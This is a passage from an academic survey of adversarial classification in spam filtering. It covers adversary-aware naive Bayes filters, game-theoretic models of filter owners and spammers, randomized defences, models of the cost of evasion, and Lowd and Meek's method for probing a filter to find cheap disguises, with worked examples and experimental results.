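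The theorem gives the filter a way to search. If undoing one change produces a message that the spammer would not turn back into x′, then no origin of x′ involves that change. So the filter undoes each candidate change separately and runs the spammer's algorithm on the result. Without "corpus", the message in the example has a gap of 1.6, and the spammer would add the strongest missing word, which is "corpus". It passes, and so does "syntax". If the email had contained "syntax" and "dialect" instead, "dialect" would have failed, because a spammer in need of another word would have chosen "corpus" first. (Either word would close the gap at the same price. The proof treats the cheapest disguise as unique, so the filter must break ties in the same way as the spammer.)

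**Bounds replace the full sum.** Each word in the table is absent from 99% of spam and present in 1%, so removing one from a message makes it 99 times as probable under spam. Write r_i for this ratio for word i. The single removals that passed the test are certainly origins, and at most every combination of them is one too. The sum therefore lies between

P(x′|+) · Σ r_i and P(x′|+) · [Π (1 + r_i) − 1]

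In the example, the bounds are 99 + 99 = 198 and 100 × 100 − 1 = 9,999 times P(x′|+). Counting x′ itself adds one more, so the message is 199 to 10,000 times as probable under spam as the ordinary filter estimates. This adds between 5.3 and 9.2 to its log odds. The gap rises from −1.6 to at least 3.7, and the aware filter blocks the message. The increase is large because spammers add both words to spam much more often than the words occur there by chance.

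When both bounds lead to the same classification, the filter needs no further calculation. Otherwise it can check the combinations one by one, if there are few. Dalvi and colleagues used only the lower bound in their experiments and found that it worked well. This bound understates the probability of spam, so the errors it introduces let spam through and never block legitimate mail. The aware filter took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

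### How the two filters performed

The team tested both filters on Ling-Spam, which has 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, and on Email-Data, which has 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones about conferences and jobs. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing each collection into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. The table gives the results for Ling-Spam, with the number of missed spam messages before the slash and blocked legitimate messages after it.

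| Spammer's changes | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Added words, priced per word | Ordinary | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Added words, priced per word | Aware | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Added words, priced by length | Ordinary | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Added words, priced by length | Aware | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
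| Synonyms | Ordinary | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Synonyms | Aware | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

These counts give an average utility per message if a correct decision scores 1, missed spam scores −1 and, at the lowest penalty, a blocked legitimate message scores −10. On untouched mail, the ordinary filter classifies 2,797 of the 2,893 messages correctly and scores (2,797 − 94 − 20) / 2,893 = 0.93. Once the spammer adds words, it scores (2,410 − 481 − 20) / 2,893 = 0.66. The aware filter scores (2,800 − 93) / 2,893 = 0.94 on the same altered mail. With no filter, the score would be (2,412 − 481) / 2,893 = 0.67, so the ordinary filter under attack is slightly worse than no filter. On Email-Data, where most messages are spam, the attack pushed the ordinary filter's utility below zero.

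When the spammer adds words, the aware filter misses almost exactly as much spam as the ordinary filter misses on untouched mail, at every penalty. This is what we would expect if the aware filter recognises nearly every disguise. The spammer had no reason to change the other 94 messages, because the ordinary filter would have delivered them anyway. When the spammer uses synonyms, the aware filter recovers only part of the loss. At the lowest penalty, the attack lowers the ordinary filter to 0.71, while the aware filter reaches 0.88.

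The aware filter also blocks fewer legitimate messages than the ordinary filter does, although the spammer never alters legitimate mail. A legitimate email that the ordinary filter wrongly blocks often has a small gap, which a spammer would have closed with a word or two. The open gap is therefore evidence that the email is legitimate, because the aware filter assigns zero probability to a spammer leaving it open.

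The evidence for this effect on Ling-Spam comes from only one or two emails. At the highest penalty, the ordinary filter scores 0.54 on untouched mail and the aware filter scores 0.89 on mail with added words, but a single legitimate message accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Naveiro and colleagues later found a larger effect, using a filter that works with a range of possible costs for the spammer instead of exact values. The spammer in their tests could add up to two words. On the Spambase collection, the ordinary filter blocked 6.6% of legitimate mail and theirs blocked 3.7%. On a collection that includes mail from the energy company Enron, the shares were 28.3% and 13.2%. On Ling-Spam they hardly differed, at 4.0% and 3.9%, but adding two words got all the spam past the ordinary filter and 5.7% of it past the filter that anticipated the attack.

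Dalvi and colleagues also tested a change in the mail that had nothing to do with the filter. They trained both filters on Ling-Spam and ran them on Email-Data, leaving out the share of spam because it differs so much between the two datasets. Both filters did only marginally worse than when trained on Email-Data.

### When both sides keep adapting

In practice, the spammer would notice that the old disguises no longer work. Dalvi and colleagues simulated the spammer's adaptation for word addition on Ling-Spam. At the end of each round, the spammer trains a new naive Bayes model on the aware filter's classifications and works out the best response to that model. The aware filter then takes the same model as its starting point and corrects for the spammer's response to it. The spammer therefore treats the aware filter as if it were naive Bayes. The team defended this simplification by showing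 that the new model performed about as well as the aware filter.

The aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, and its margin was widest at a penalty of 1000. But the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the utility alternated between two values.

This happens because a good word stops working after the spammer uses it widely, and works again after the spammer drops it. "Syntax", in the earlier example, starts with log odds of −3.1 when present, because it occurs in 1% of spam and 23% of legitimate mail. The spammer adds it to nearly every message. Almost all the spam used to train the next model then contains the word, so its log odds rise to about +1.5 and the spammer stops using it. In the following round its log odds return to −3.1, and the spammer starts using it again.

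Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that a simpler contest behaves similarly. Their attacker can shift every feature of every input by up to ε, and the defender retrains a linear classifier on the shifted data each round. If a feature averages 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and ε is 0.5, the attacker moves the averages to −0.2 and 0.2, so the retrained classifier gives the feature a weight with the wrong sign. The attacker's best response is then to push in the opposite direction, which moves the averages to 0.8 and −0.8, and retraining reverses the sign again. The proof covers every feature whose average is within ε of zero. If there are enough of these features and the training method penalises large weights strongly enough, the classifier never converges.

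The same contest has an equilibrium in which the classifier gives such features no weight. Such a spam filter would ignore words that spammers can easily add. Alternating best responses do not reach this equilibrium, because each side responds only to the other's latest move.

### Spammers who do not behave as assumed

In all of the 2004 experiments, the simulated spammer has exactly the costs and gain that the filter's owner assumes, so the results show how well the correction works when the model of the spammer is right. Some of what happens when the model is wrong can be derived from the 2004 formulas. The next two results are derived this way, for two kinds of spammer that Dalvi and colleagues did not test.

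Suppose the spammer in the example also adds "dialect", which raises the total cost from 2 to 3. The gap falls from −1.6 to −4.6. By Lemma 5.1, a word can now be an addition only if removing it raises the log odds by more than 4.6, and no word in the message has an effect that large. The filter therefore finds no origins, keeps the ordinary probability and delivers the spam.

If the spammer removed the surplus word, the ordinary filter would still deliver the message, so the surplus word always fails the lemma's test and the true original never enters the sum. The aware filter can still block the message if it finds some other origin, but only when the message contains a word whose effect is greater than that of the surplus word plus the margin by which the message would pass without it. A spammer can avoid this by choosing words of similar strength, and the extra word costs 1 against a gain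 of 20. The spammer need not even intend to defeat the aware filter, since one who is unsure of the threshold would add a spare word to be safe.

On untouched mail at a penalty of 10, the ordinary filter catches 387 of the 481 spam messages. The spammer could have disguised every one of them for less than the gain, because all 481 got through once the spammer added words. The aware filter assumes the spammer would have done so, and therefore assigns each of the 387 a probability of zero under spam. If a spammer sends them undisguised, and both filters use the same words as features, the aware filter delivers them all, by the same rule that rescues legitimate messages with a small gap.

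This fault is fairly easy to repair. If the owner assumes that one spammer in ten never disguises anything, a tenth of the original probability remains. That lowers a message's log odds by 2.3, so an undisguised message with a gap of 5 still has a gap of 2.7. The filter by Naveiro and colleagues applies this principle by weighting every possible original, including the message as received, by the probability that the spammer would have turned it into the message received.

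A filter needs a different defence against spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* describes one by Jorgensen and colleagues, who divide each email into several segments and classify the segments as a collection instead of adding up all the words together. Such words in one segment then need not cancel out the sales pitch in another, however many the spammer adds.

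Both weaknesses persist because neither player in the model looks for them. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, object that the 2004 spammer does not respond optimally to the improved filter. The game ends once the filter's owner has responded to the spammer. The repeated version only partly meets the objection. Its spammer reacts to the aware filter's classifications but responds to a naive Bayes imitation of that filter, and a similar average score does not give the imitation the same blind spots. A spammer who sent test messages to the aware filter itself could discover that undisguised spam gets through. Later models change the order of moves so that the spammer responds to the filter in use.

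Dalvi and colleagues put this problem first among their open questions. They wanted to find the spammer's best strategy against an aware filter, then the best filter against that strategy, and to learn when this sequence reaches an equilibrium. They also had no method for players who do not know each other's costs, attackers who make mistakes, several spammers at once, or classifiers other than naive Bayes. Their definition of the game leaves out attackers who send less spam after a filter catches some of it.

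They also wrote that, because attackers are resourceful, somebody will always have to intervene, for instance by adding new features between rounds. An adversary-aware filter can anticipate only the changes on its list. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports tests of text-message filters against alterations such as inserted spaces, invisible characters and look-alike letters. Every filtering app in the study, on Android and iOS, was considerably vulnerable to altered messages.

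## Who moves last, and what the filter does not know

In the 2004 game, the filter's owner moves last, and both sides know each other's costs and gains. Changing either assumption can change which filter the owner should use.

### Three orders of play

Suppose an owner can choose between three filters. The ordinary filter blocks plain spam but delivers spam with added words. The aware filter does the reverse. A strict filter blocks both, but it also blocks more legitimate mail than the other two.

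Each delivered spam message costs the owner 10. For each spam message sent, blocked legitimate mail also costs the owner an average of 2 with the ordinary filter, 1 with the aware filter and 5 with the strict one. A delivered message is worth 4 to the spammer, and adding words costs 1. Each cell of the table gives the owner's payoff and then the spammer's.

| Filter | Plain spam | Spam with added words |
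|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2, 0 | −12, 3 |
| Aware | −11, 4 | −1, −1 |
| Strict | −5, 0 | −5, −1 |

The 2004 sequence begins with the ordinary filter. The spammer adds words, which raises the spammer's payoff from 0 to 3, and the owner's best reply is the aware filter, with a loss of 1. But a spammer who gets another turn will go back to plain spam, and the owner will lose 11.

Now suppose the owner has to commit to one filter before the spammer replies. The owner would lose 12 with the ordinary filter, 11 with the aware one and 5 with the strict one, so the owner should choose the strict filter.

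If the spammer must commit first, the owner answers plain spam with the ordinary filter and added words with the aware one. The spammer gets 0 from plain spam and −1 from added words, so the spammer sends plain spam and the owner uses the ordinary filter, which makes three different filters from the same payoffs.

### A spammer who commits first

Dalvi and colleagues left open whether the contest between filter and spammer ever settles down. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton looked for an equilibrium where it does in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*. In their model, the spammer chooses one transformation for all spam, and the filter's owner then trains the best classifier for the result. Unlike the spammer in the 2004 model, this one foresees the owner's reply. They state that once the two sides reach the equilibrium, neither gains by changing strategy in later rounds, so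 the model has none of the oscillation that Dalvi and colleagues saw.

A spam message that gets through earns the spammer g − a·d, where g is the profit from an unchanged message, d is the L1 size of the change, and a is the profit lost per unit of change. Both sides know these numbers. Kantarcioglu and colleagues ran the model on artificial data with six features, setting g to 1. When both kinds of error cost the filter's owner the same, a spammer who changed nothing earned 0.19 per message on average. When changes were free, the average rose to 0.50, but with a at 0.2 the best transformation they found earned only 0.20, so even a modest cost removed nearly all the benefit of disguise.

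They concluded that the owner should choose features that are expensive to alter. As examples, they gave two measures they said had reduced the share of spam in 2005: checking the network address a message comes from, and blocking the channel through which infected home computers send mail directly. Changing the wording of a message costs spammers far less. The simulation used no real email, so it doesn't estimate how much accuracy a spam filter would gain.

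Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected to the order of moves. If the spammer commits first, the filter's owner knows how future spam will differ from past spam and only has to train an ordinary classifier on the altered data. Real spammers do not reveal their plans, and they can test a filter already in use.

### A filter that commits first

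Brückner and Scheffer therefore made the owner the leader. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) calls the leader-follower equilibrium the natural one for security, where researchers assume that attackers can observe the defender's strategy.

In the 2011 model, unlike the 2004 one, the cost of changing a message is half the squared straight-line distance between its old and new features, multiplied by a weight ρ. Small changes therefore have a very low cost and large ones a very high cost. The spammer also has losses that rise smoothly with the score the filter gives a message, instead of a fixed gain to compare with the cost.

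The spammer's best response is to move each message directly away from the features that the filter associates with spam. In one version of the model, every message moves by the same amount, while in another, which uses a logistic loss, the messages with the highest spam scores move furthest. Under the 2004 rule, the spammer is most likely to give up on those same messages.

This smoothness makes the mathematics manageable, but it requires features that can take any value, so an altered email may contain 0.3 of a word. The distance formula also does not ensure that the altered message still sells anything. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) addresses this second problem by limiting what the simulated attacker may change.

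The owner's task is still hard, because judging any candidate filter requires first solving the spammer's problem. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) notes that such two-level problems are generally NP-hard, which severely limits the model's practical use, and offers faster methods for squared-error losses. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) continues the search for faster methods.

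Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of real email, in the order it had arrived. Three of the collections covered between about three and seven years. Each filter learned from 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, drawn from the oldest 4,000, and then classified the later mail. The researchers didn't simulate any attacks, so the spam changed only as real spam had. They scored the filters by F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a filter catches most spam and blocks little legitimate mail.

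The later mail in each of the four collections was divided into 20 periods, which gives 80 comparisons between any two filters. The leader-follower filter with logistic loss was significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, in 69 of them and significantly worse in 6. Against logistic regression, another standard method, the counts were 57 and 5. In the fourth collection, which covers only three months, the methods hardly differed.

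These results show that the filter keeps performing well over time, but they don't show that anticipating spammers is the reason. A filter trained to withstand shifts in its features should also perform better under ordinary drift, such as a new advertising campaign. The filter's advantage also shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that part of it came from the game making the filter less likely to overfit a small sample.

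### When neither side sees the other's move

An owner who retrains often can also react to the spammer, and email providers do not publish their filters. For such cases, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied a game in which both sides move at the same time. The owner then needs to play a Nash equilibrium, which is sensible only if both sides are rational, they know each other's costs and there is just one equilibrium. If there are two and each side picks a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly.

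In the table of three filters, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, since one side always wants to switch. The 2012 model avoids this if the penalties for changes are large enough. One weight sets the owner's penalty for complicated filters, and another sets the spammer's penalty for altering messages. When all emails count equally, the game has exactly one equilibrium if the product of these weights is at least 1. In the experiments, the team's algorithms still converged to a single equilibrium when the product was 0.25.

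The model also lets legitimate senders alter their mail, but they change very little. In the collection from an email provider, spammers at equilibrium added about 22 words to the average message and removed 31, while legitimate senders changed fewer than two. This supports the 2004 game's simpler assumption that only spammers alter their messages.

Brückner and colleagues also measured the equilibrium filter's gains and losses by testing it on unaltered mail and on mail altered by a simulated equilibrium player. The table gives F-measures for logistic regression and its equilibrium version.

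| Collection | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: equilibrium | Altered: ordinary | Altered: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the equilibrium filter gains 0.013 if the spammer plays the equilibrium strategy and loses 0.033 if the spammer does nothing. Judging by these averages, the filter is worth using only if the spammer plays that strategy more than about 72% of the time. For the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14%.

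The two papers used the same collections, so their orders of play can be compared. In the 2011 tests, the leader-follower filter with logistic loss beat the equilibrium version of logistic regression in 16 comparisons and lost in 14. A leader-follower filter that assumed a linear loss for the spammer won 17 and lost 33. On this mail, the assumption about the spammer's losses made more difference than the assumption about who moves first.

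### Why an owner might choose at random

An owner who commits first can do better than the strict filter in the table by choosing between the two filters at random for each message. Suppose the owner uses the ordinary filter a quarter of the time and the strict one otherwise. Added words then work a quarter of the time, so their expected gain is 4 × ¼ = 1, which equals their cost. A spammer who changes a message only when the gain exceeds the cost will send plain spam, which both filters block. The owner loses ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 5 = 4.25 on average, compared with 5 under the strict filter alone.

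The coin works here because words cost something. If they were free, the spammer would add them for any chance of success.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied randomization against attackers who can make alterations without penalty. They first proved that if the owner can learn a filter efficiently, an attacker who sees enough of its outputs can learn to imitate it. They then asked how an owner should divide the work between two filters.

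Suppose that the filters disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and that the owner uses filter 1 with probability p. A targeted attacker crafts one message to get past one filter. A message built to beat filter 1 always succeeds when the owner uses that filter, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ when the owner uses the other. Its overall chance is

p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ

A message built to beat filter 2 gets through with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker picks whichever message is more likely to get through, so the owner does best with p = ½, even if one filter is much more accurate than the other. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

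The benefit is small if both filters are good. Two filters that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so choosing between them by coin toss stops at most 5% of targeted attacks. Vorobeychik and Li point out the odd consequence that more accurate filters do worse against this attacker.

For indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of messages, they found the owner should usually use the more accurate filter every time. They thought spam tends to be indiscriminate, while spear phishing, fraudulent email written for a particular victim, is more targeted. Their result does not rule out randomizing against a spammer who incurs a cost for each change, because their model includes no such cost for the owner to exploit.

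*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) defines the cost differently. Each possible attack has a reward, which is smaller for milder attacks, and an attacker who is caught incurs a fixed penalty. If the owner always blocked attacks above a certain reward, the attacker would stay just below it, so in most cases the owner must randomize.

For example, suppose that three attacks earn 1, 2 and 3, the penalty is 4, and the owner never blocks the mildest. If the owner catches the middle one with probability ¼ and the strongest with probability ½, each attack earns 1 on average, so the attacker has no reason to prefer a stronger one. The owner can do this by blocking both stronger attacks a quarter of the time, only the strongest another quarter, and nothing the rest of the time.

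Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the owner loses nothing by considering only such thresholds on the attacker's reward. With n possible attacks, this reduces the number of filters to consider from 2ⁿ to n + 1. However, they assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. This fits a malicious app that has made money before a store removes it, but they acknowledge that it does not fit spam, since a user never sees a blocked message.

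### Applicants instead of spammers

Researchers in another field use the same best response but view the person who makes the changes much more kindly. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts well how a child does at school, but if a school used it to decide admissions, parents could buy books and leave them unread. The paper calls this "gaming" and defines it as neither dishonest nor against the rules.

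In their game, the school publishes a classifier and the applicant responds. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the gain is 2. A rejected applicant with features x finds the acceptable version y with the lowest cost c(x, y) and changes to it if c(x, y) < 2. This is the 2004 rule with ΔU_A set to 2. Only relative costs matter, so setting the gain to 2 is harmless as long as every applicant has the same gain.

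The 2004 game is not zero-sum, although Hardt and colleagues describe it that way to distinguish it from their own work. But they are right that the players' interests differ between the two models. A good student and a good school both benefit from an admission, while the 2004 model gives legitimate senders no payoff.

They also defend the order of moves on principle. A classifier is hard to keep secret, because details leak and outsiders can infer them from its decisions, and in some areas the law requires openness.

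Suppose the school wants to admit children from households with more than 50 books, and each book costs 0.05. If admission is worth 2, it is worthwhile to buy up to 39 books. With the bar at 90, every household with more than 50 books will meet it and no other household will, so the school makes no mistakes. But a household with 60 books has to spend 1.5 on another 30 to get a place it already deserved, and the school's payoff doesn't include that expense because it measures only accuracy.

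Raising the threshold this way would not work for spam. It relies on deserving applicants making changes too, but people who write ordinary email do not adjust it to suit a filter, so a stricter threshold would block their mail.

Hardt and colleagues call the cost in the books example separable. In its simplest form, each set of features x has a value g(x), and moving from x to y costs max(0, g(y) − g(x)). The school can then find a nearly optimal classifier quickly, because it only needs to choose one threshold on g. But this kind of cost is zero for some changes that would have a positive cost in the 2004 model. If every word adds the same amount to g, a spammer can replace any word with any other at no cost.

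For costs in general, even coming close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no small adjustment would improve, unless P = PLS. That equality would make a large family of difficult local-search problems easy.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They based the costs on the revenue a spammer would lose, for example by removing a link to malicious software. Their classifier beat a standard support vector machine even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong. Hybrids of the two were often both accurate and resistant to gaming.

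### When the owner has to guess the costs

Most of these models still assume that both sides have full information. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) observes that Brückner and Scheffer assume the attacker knows the filter and the defender knows the attacker's costs and possible actions. But past mail may reveal very little about those costs. When Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the spammer's cost weight from the newest mail in their training data, almost any value gave the same score, so they used fixed values instead.

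An owner who misjudges the spammer's costs can do badly. If adding words really costs 0.5 instead of 1, the spammer will add them against the owner who uses the ordinary filter a quarter of the time, because they still bring in 1 on average. That owner then loses ¼ × 12 + ¾ × 5 = 6.75, which is worse than using the strict filter all the time.

*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* illustrates the general problem with a game ranger who plans patrols around a forecast of where the elephants will be. Poachers see the patrols and know where the elephants really are. The ranger's plan is best for the forecast, but its success depends on how the poachers respond to the elephants' actual locations.

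An owner who is unsure of the cost can hedge. Suppose it seems equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. Using the ordinary filter a quarter of the time gives an average loss of (4.25 + 6.75) / 2 = 5.5. Using it an eighth of the time makes added words unprofitable at either cost, and the owner loses 4.625 in both cases.

Naveiro and colleagues apply this principle to individual emails with a method called adversarial risk analysis. The owner chooses a probability distribution for everything unknown about the spammer, such as the price of a word or the value of a delivered message. A program draws one value from each distribution and works out what a spammer with those values would do with message x. After 1,000 draws, the share of cases in which the spammer turns x into x′ gives an estimate of the probability p(x → x′). The filter uses these probabilities to weight every possible original, x′ included:

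P_A(x′|+) = Σ p(x → x′) · P(x|+)

If the owner knew the spammer's costs and beliefs exactly, every p(x → x′) would be 0 or 1, as in the 2004 formula.

The spammer's expectations are the hardest part to model. Whether changing a message is worthwhile depends on how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to block the altered version. That depends on what the spammer thinks the owner expects, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues end this regress by assuming that the spammer's estimate is somewhere around the owner's estimate of the probability that the altered message is spam.

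In the main test of the filter based on risk analysis, on the Spambase collection, a simulated spammer could add one word to each message. That filter classified 91.9% of the resulting mail correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary filter. The spammer's true costs and gains were at the centre of the distributions that the filter's owner had assumed.

The team then compared their risk-analysis filter with a version of the same model that treats the owner's guess about the spammer's expectations as a known fact. This version stands in for the game-theoretic approach of 2004, though it is not the 2004 algorithm. When the guess was nearly right, the two did about equally well, and allowing for too much uncertainty reduced accuracy. When the guess was far off, the version that relied on it lost accuracy, while the risk-analysis filter stayed above 89%. In another test, with a different pattern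 of errors, it stayed above 87%.

This comparison varied only what the spammer expected the filter to do, not the spammer's costs. The owner put the cost of a word between 0.4 and 0.6, while getting a blocked message delivered was worth about 10 to the spammer. Even at the top of that range, a word costs the spammer far less than a delivered message is worth, so these experiments show little about how the method would perform if the owner had badly misjudged the costs.

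## What it costs to change a feature

The models so far use a single number, W(x, x′), for the spammer's total cost of altering a message. That total can include at least three costs: the effort or money spent on the change, the sales lost because the altered message persuades fewer people, and the cost of finding out which changes work.

### Three costs in one number

Dalvi and colleagues had the first two in mind. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, based their cost for spam on lost sales. They start from xᵃ, the version of the email that makes the best sales pitch, and charge for every departure from it:

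a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The weight aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name probably costs more than removing most other words, so the name gets a larger weight. In the uniform version every weight is 1, and the cost is the number of words added or removed.

The third cost, testing messages against the filter, does not arise in the 2004 game because the spammer already knows the filter. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, gave their attacker one budget for changes and another for test messages, since each test requires sending real email. An attacker who cannot find a disguise within both budgets sends the original message. Separate budgets keep the two costs distinct, but they also prevent the attacker from running extra tests to find a disguise that changes fewer words, which a real spammer can do.

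A spammer who disguises a message spends the effort whether or not the message gets through, but loses sales only if it does. Suppose that a delivered message is worth 4, a disguise costs 3, and the disguised message has an even chance of delivery. If the 3 is effort, the expected payoff is ½ × 4 − 3 = −1. If it is lost sales, the expected payoff is ½ × (4 − 3) = 0.5, and the disguise is worthwhile. This difference doesn't matter in the 2004 game because the spammer knows in advance how the filter will classify a message and never uses a disguise that fails.

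The costs also grow differently when the same text goes to many people. In the 2004 model the spammer pays W for each message, but a spammer who rewrites a template does the work once. Suppose the rewriting takes work worth 50, and each delivered copy earns 0.001 on average. The rewriting is never worth it for a single message, but it is for a mailing with a million delivered copies, which earn 1,000. If the new wording also puts off three buyers in ten, the spammer loses another 300 and still makes 650. Unlike the work of rewriting, the lost sales grow with every copy. Because messages that share a template share the cost of rewriting it, the spammer has to decide on them together, rather than separately as in the 2004 model.

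### Substitutes that cost less than their parts

In the 2004 model, W is the sum of the costs of changing individual features. Li and Vorobeychik showed how this sum can overstate the spammer's cost. If a filter records which words are present, replacing "money" with "cash" changes two features, even though the message loses little or nothing.

They therefore group features into equivalence classes, such as synonyms or words that differ by a letter or two. Writing Fᵢ for the class of feature i, they define the cost as

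c(x′, xᵃ) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢᵃ|

where the minimum is over the features j in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed. A word that disappears costs nothing if another word from its class has taken its place. The table applies both formulas to a message that contains "money" but not "cash", with all weights at 1 and these two words forming a class.

| Edit | Lowd and Meek | Li and Vorobeychik |
|---|---|---|
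| Remove "money" | 1 | 1 |
| Add "cash" | 1 | 1 |
| Do both | 2 | 0 |

If the class also includes "funds", and the message contains both "money" and "funds", the spammer can replace both words with a single "cash". This change costs 3 under the first formula and still nothing under the second.

A cost of zero is as extreme as a cost of 3, because some readers will trust an advertisement less if it contains a misspelling such as "claerance" for "clearance", one of the paper's examples. The 2004 synonym scenario is a compromise between the two. Its features are positions in the text, so replacing a word counts as one change and costs 1. Whether costs are additive therefore depends on how the filter describes a message as well as on what the spammer does.

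Li and Vorobeychik simulated attackers on the Enron email collection and found that substitution significantly lowered the cost of evasion, and that larger classes lowered it further. They then trained four kinds of classifier on different numbers of features, from 5 to 1,000. Designers normally drop weak features to avoid overfitting, and on unaltered mail the error was lowest with a moderate number of features. Under attack, the best number tended to be higher. If a filter measures "money" but has dropped "cash", the spammer can avoid the measured word by writing "cash" instead.

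One remedy is to use a single feature for a whole class of substitutable words, recording whether any of them is present. On the Enron mail, this often did significantly better than Brückner and Scheffer's leader-follower filters, but on Ling-Spam it did relatively poorly. Li and Vorobeychik also built a leader-follower filter that accounts for attackers who can substitute words. It had lower error than the alternatives on all three of their datasets, but the simulated attackers followed the rules it was designed for.

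### Old domains and new ones

Costs can also depend on the direction of a change. A phishing site imitates a trusted website to collect passwords or card numbers, and many detectors treat a recently registered domain as a warning sign. *Detecting Phishing sites Without Visiting them* (2022) sets the limit for a recent domain at 12 months. An attacker can register a new domain today, but to get an old one they must wait up to a year for a new domain to age or find an old one to buy.

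The 2004 filter's semi-metric assumption allows a change and its reverse to have different costs. Lowd and Meek's formula assigns the same cost to an increase as to an equal decrease. This is harmless for words, since a word in the spammer's ideal message can only be removed and a missing one can only be added. But it is wrong for the age of a domain, because adding a year would cost the same as subtracting one.

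The cost of waiting also does not add up feature by feature. The same 2022 paper checks whether a site's security certificate is at least a year old. A domain and a certificate can age during the same year, but adding their separate costs counts that year twice. Similar features can also differ greatly in cost. *NoPhish* (Thaçi, Halili and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of a domain's registration as a feature, because trustworthy owners regularly pay several years in advance. A phisher can also pay in advance and get a long registration without waiting.

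### Finding a disguise by trial and error

Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic that a spammer would know the filter perfectly. In their version, the spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can submit any other message to see whether the filter blocks it. The task, which they call adversarial classifier reverse engineering, is to find a message that the filter delivers at the lowest possible cost, or within a fixed multiple of it. The spammer doesn't have to learn the whole filter, but the number of tests may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

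Finding the lowest-cost disguise is easiest when the filter adds up weighted features that can take any value. The spammer then needs to change only one feature, the one with the largest weight relative to the cost of changing it. The spammer can estimate the weights as precisely as necessary by adjusting each feature until the filter's verdict flips.

Words are harder, because the spammer can add each missing word only once and may need to add several. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever change the classification is NP-complete. The answer may depend on whether some combination of other words brings the total almost exactly to the threshold.

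Yet if every change costs the same, a simple procedure finds a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum. The spammer starts with the delivered message, lists every word in which it differs from the ideal pitch, and repeats two steps:

1. Undo any change that the message does not need in order to get through.
2. Replace any two changes with one new change, if the message still gets through.

In the earlier example, change A lowers the log odds by 3, B by 2 and C by 4, and the spammer has to close a gap of 4. A spammer who has made changes A and B can't undo either one and still close the gap, but can replace both with C. If each change costs 1, this halves the total cost. The spammer learns from the filter's verdicts that C is enough, without learning the three numbers.

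To see why the procedure cannot stop too early, suppose the cheapest disguise makes m changes and the procedure has stopped at one with more than 2m. For simplicity, assume the two disguises share no changes. The full proof sets shared changes aside. Let G be the gap of the ideal pitch. Together, the m changes close this gap, so the best of them closes at least G/m. If we leave out any one of the procedure's changes, the rest close less than G, because otherwise the first step would have undone that change. At least 2m changes remain, which is enough to form m pairs, so some pair closes less than G/m. Replacing that pair with the best change from the cheapest disguise would still get the message through. The second step would have found this replacement, so the procedure could not have stopped.

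The argument needs equal prices. If C cost more than A and B together, replacing them with C would make the disguise more expensive.

Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of the attack on two filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, which recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy model, a form of logistic regression. Both used almost 290,000 features. Lowd and Meek set both to block 10% of legitimate mail, though they thought inconsistent labels inflated this figure. The simulated spammer could change words from a dictionary of 23,000, or from a list of 1,000 that were either the most common or chosen at random. The researchers ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination. The table gives medians.

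| Filter | Word list | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
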